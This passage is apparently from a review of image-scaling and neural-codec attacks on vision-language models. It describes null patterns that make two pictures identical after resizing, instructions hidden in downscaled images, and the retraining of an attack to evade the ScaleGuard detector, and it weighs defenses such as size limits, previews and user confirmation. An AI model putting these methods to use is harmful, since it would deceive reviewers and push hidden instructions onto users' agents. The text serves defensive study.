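Area averaging is the best-known remedy for skipped pixels, but it has the smallest possible null patterns. Brightening one pixel and darkening its neighbor by the same amount creates one. Reducing one problem can therefore worsen the other, and no filter in the table is safe at every ratio.

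The researchers then examined 20 bicubic configurations of vision-language and related image models, each combining a model's resizer with a particular input and output size. They could construct null patterns for the 17 that shrink pictures by a whole number (2, 3, 4 or 6), but not for the three that shrink them by 1.5 or 2.5. At 1.5, a null pattern would need to change pixel values by more than five billion levels. These configurations shrink pictures to between 224 and 576 pixels a side, far above the 64 pixels at which hidden text worked best, so content can disappear without extreme shrinking.

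A verdict of "non-constructible" means that no ready-made pattern of this type cancels exactly on every picture. Two particular pictures can still become identical when the resizer rounds its results. For example, a program that turns three pixels into two maps 256³ possible inputs to at most 256² outputs, so an average of at least 256 inputs must share each output.

### Why more reasoning doesn't help

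To test the patterns on real models, Cakiroglu and colleagues made pairs of pictures with different correct answers to the same question. For example, one picture had two visible bands and the other had three, and the answer depended on the number of bands. They ran each pair through the model's own image processor and checked that its entire output was bit-for-bit identical for both pictures.

All 45 pairs passed this check, on three models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. None of the 147 comparison cases passed, including patterns of the same strength that weren't null patterns. VisualPRM-8B was the hardest because its processor shrinks sections of the picture by a factor of two and shrinks the whole picture by a factor of six to make an overview, so the pattern had to vanish in both. The researchers could compare the models' scores for 18 pairs, and the two pictures in each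 pair scored the same.

If t(x) = t(z), then f(t(x)) = f(t(z)). Normalize-and-predict uses this equation to guarantee that an attacker's harmless edit can't change the model's answer. Here the edit changes the correct answer, and the same equation guarantees that the model can't respond to it. Any answer the model gives is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so its accuracy on the pair is exactly 50%. With random sampling, individual answers may differ, but each answer is equally likely for both pictures. Longer reasoning, a second look at the same input, or a vote over many answers can't help the model tell the pictures apart, because all of them start from the same data.

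Only new information about the original, such as a higher-resolution crop, can help. In a test on 80 pairs, re-encoding the middle of the picture helped on 13, made no difference on 60 and made things worse on 7. The test always cropped the middle, regardless of where the difference was, so choosing the crop more carefully would probably improve the results.

A system may also fail to detect that it needs one. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested rules that use the model's confidence or the processed picture to decide whether to use more computing on an input. The confidence rule sent all 80 pairs for re-examination or further reasoning, neither of which could help.

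These exact collisions are fragile and probably rarely occur by accident. None of 200 ordinary test pictures had a size that led to shrinking by a whole-number factor. After the researchers resized the pictures to fit, 48 could carry a pattern of useful strength, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight. Saving a picture as a JPEG before it reaches the resizer can spoil the cancellation. However, an attacker can choose a suitable picture and size, and could use a null pattern to show a reviewer a mark or digit that the model never receives.

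### Learned codecs that rebuild another picture

JPEG compression can enlarge faint differences in a picture, but it can't replace the picture with a different one. Rounding changes each coefficient by at most half a quantization step, so apart from lost color detail, the decoded picture stays within a fixed distance of the original.

A learned codec, or neural codec, has no such limit. Training makes its output resemble the input on ordinary pictures, but nothing guarantees this for a picture that an attacker has tuned. In *Control Your View*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made four such codecs turn one photograph into another. The photographs were 768 by 512 pixels, whereas earlier work had managed this only with pictures of digits 28 pixels wide.

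The usual gradient attack fails on this task because a codec copies its input so well. Following the gradient adds a faint version of the target photograph to the input, the codec reproduces that faint version, and the attack stops making progress. To succeed, the attacker must find a narrow set of inputs where the codec greatly amplifies small changes. Liang and colleagues found such inputs by starting the search with large steps, and then made the steps smaller.

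With changes of up to 10% of the brightness range, the rebuilt pictures typically differed from the target by about 18 to 31 levels out of 255, depending on the codec. The copies were rough, but the target was recognizable. Most of the attacks took thousands of steps, and the researchers compare the computation needed to attack a single picture to that needed to train a small model. The attacker also needs the codec's parameters, but this is a modest requirement because the sender and receiver of a compressed file must share the codec, and developers usually publish it.

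The attack also leaves evidence in file sizes and compression times. With changes of up to 8%, the compressed files were between 6 and 24 times their normal size on three codecs, and the fourth couldn't finish compressing the pictures within five minutes. An operator could reject unexpectedly large files, although an attacker might then look for pictures that also compress well. Comparing the codec's output with its input would be a better check when the operator has both, since the attack succeeds only if the two look different.

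In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, a neural codec resisted attack better than any other transformation when attackers used only queries to try to fool a classifier through it. Liang and colleagues' result shows that the codec itself can be attacked, as paraphrasers can be for text. It doesn't show that a codec fails as a defense, because they did not test a classifier or a vision-language model.

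### Which remedies work

The most reliable defense against scaling attacks is to avoid downscaling images. Trail of Bits recommends limiting upload size instead. Null patterns also depend on downscaling, so they fail without it. The limit must account for every resizer in the chain, because removing one from a chat application isn't enough if the model's own processor still reduces a 768-pixel image to 384 pixels. Strict limits inconvenience users, since many phone photos are several thousand pixels wide, but processing larger images at full size takes more computation.

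If shrinking is unavoidable, Trail of Bits recommends showing users a preview of what the model will receive, even in command-line tools. The preview should come from the last resizing step, just as a text filter should check the final text. A preview works well against an instruction that appears in a picture someone has just uploaded. It is much less useful when shrinking removes content, because people are more likely to notice strange new text than a small missing detail. It also doesn't help when an agent opens hundreds of web pages with nobody watching.

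ScaleGuard, an automated check by Zhao and colleagues, compares a 512-pixel view of a picture with nine smaller ones, made at three sizes with three filters. It rejects the picture if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones. On 70 attack pictures, it lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 harmless pictures.

Zhao and colleagues then adapted the attack to ScaleGuard by retraining their image generator on eight pictures that had got past the defense. On 40 new pictures, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The drop is encouraging, but one round of retraining on eight pictures is a weak test, and a determined attacker would keep retraining. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since zero rejections out of 70 is consistent with a true rate of about 4%. ScaleGuard needs ten views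 of each picture, and the researchers did not measure the delay this causes.

ScaleGuard looks for text that appears, so it isn't designed to catch content that disappears. Flagging content that disappears would cause many false alarms, because small print in ordinary documents disappears whenever a program shrinks the page.

Changing the filter or the ratio is a weaker remedy. Trail of Bits advises against searching for the least vulnerable algorithm, and the evidence supports this, since area averaging stops one kind of attack but not two others. Resizing by a slightly random factor can break a null pattern, depending on the filter. Moving from 3× to 3.01× rules out the constructed patterns for bicubic resizing, but not for bilinear resizing or area averaging.

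Trail of Bits considers the strongest defense to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data to a new address. The talk at Black Hat Europe suggests a stricter design, the action selector pattern, in which the model can only choose from a fixed list of permitted actions. Both defenses work however the instruction got into the image, but they don't help when the harm is a wrong answer. For instance, if an assistant approves a scanned contract without having received one of its clauses, it takes no unusual action that the user could refuse.
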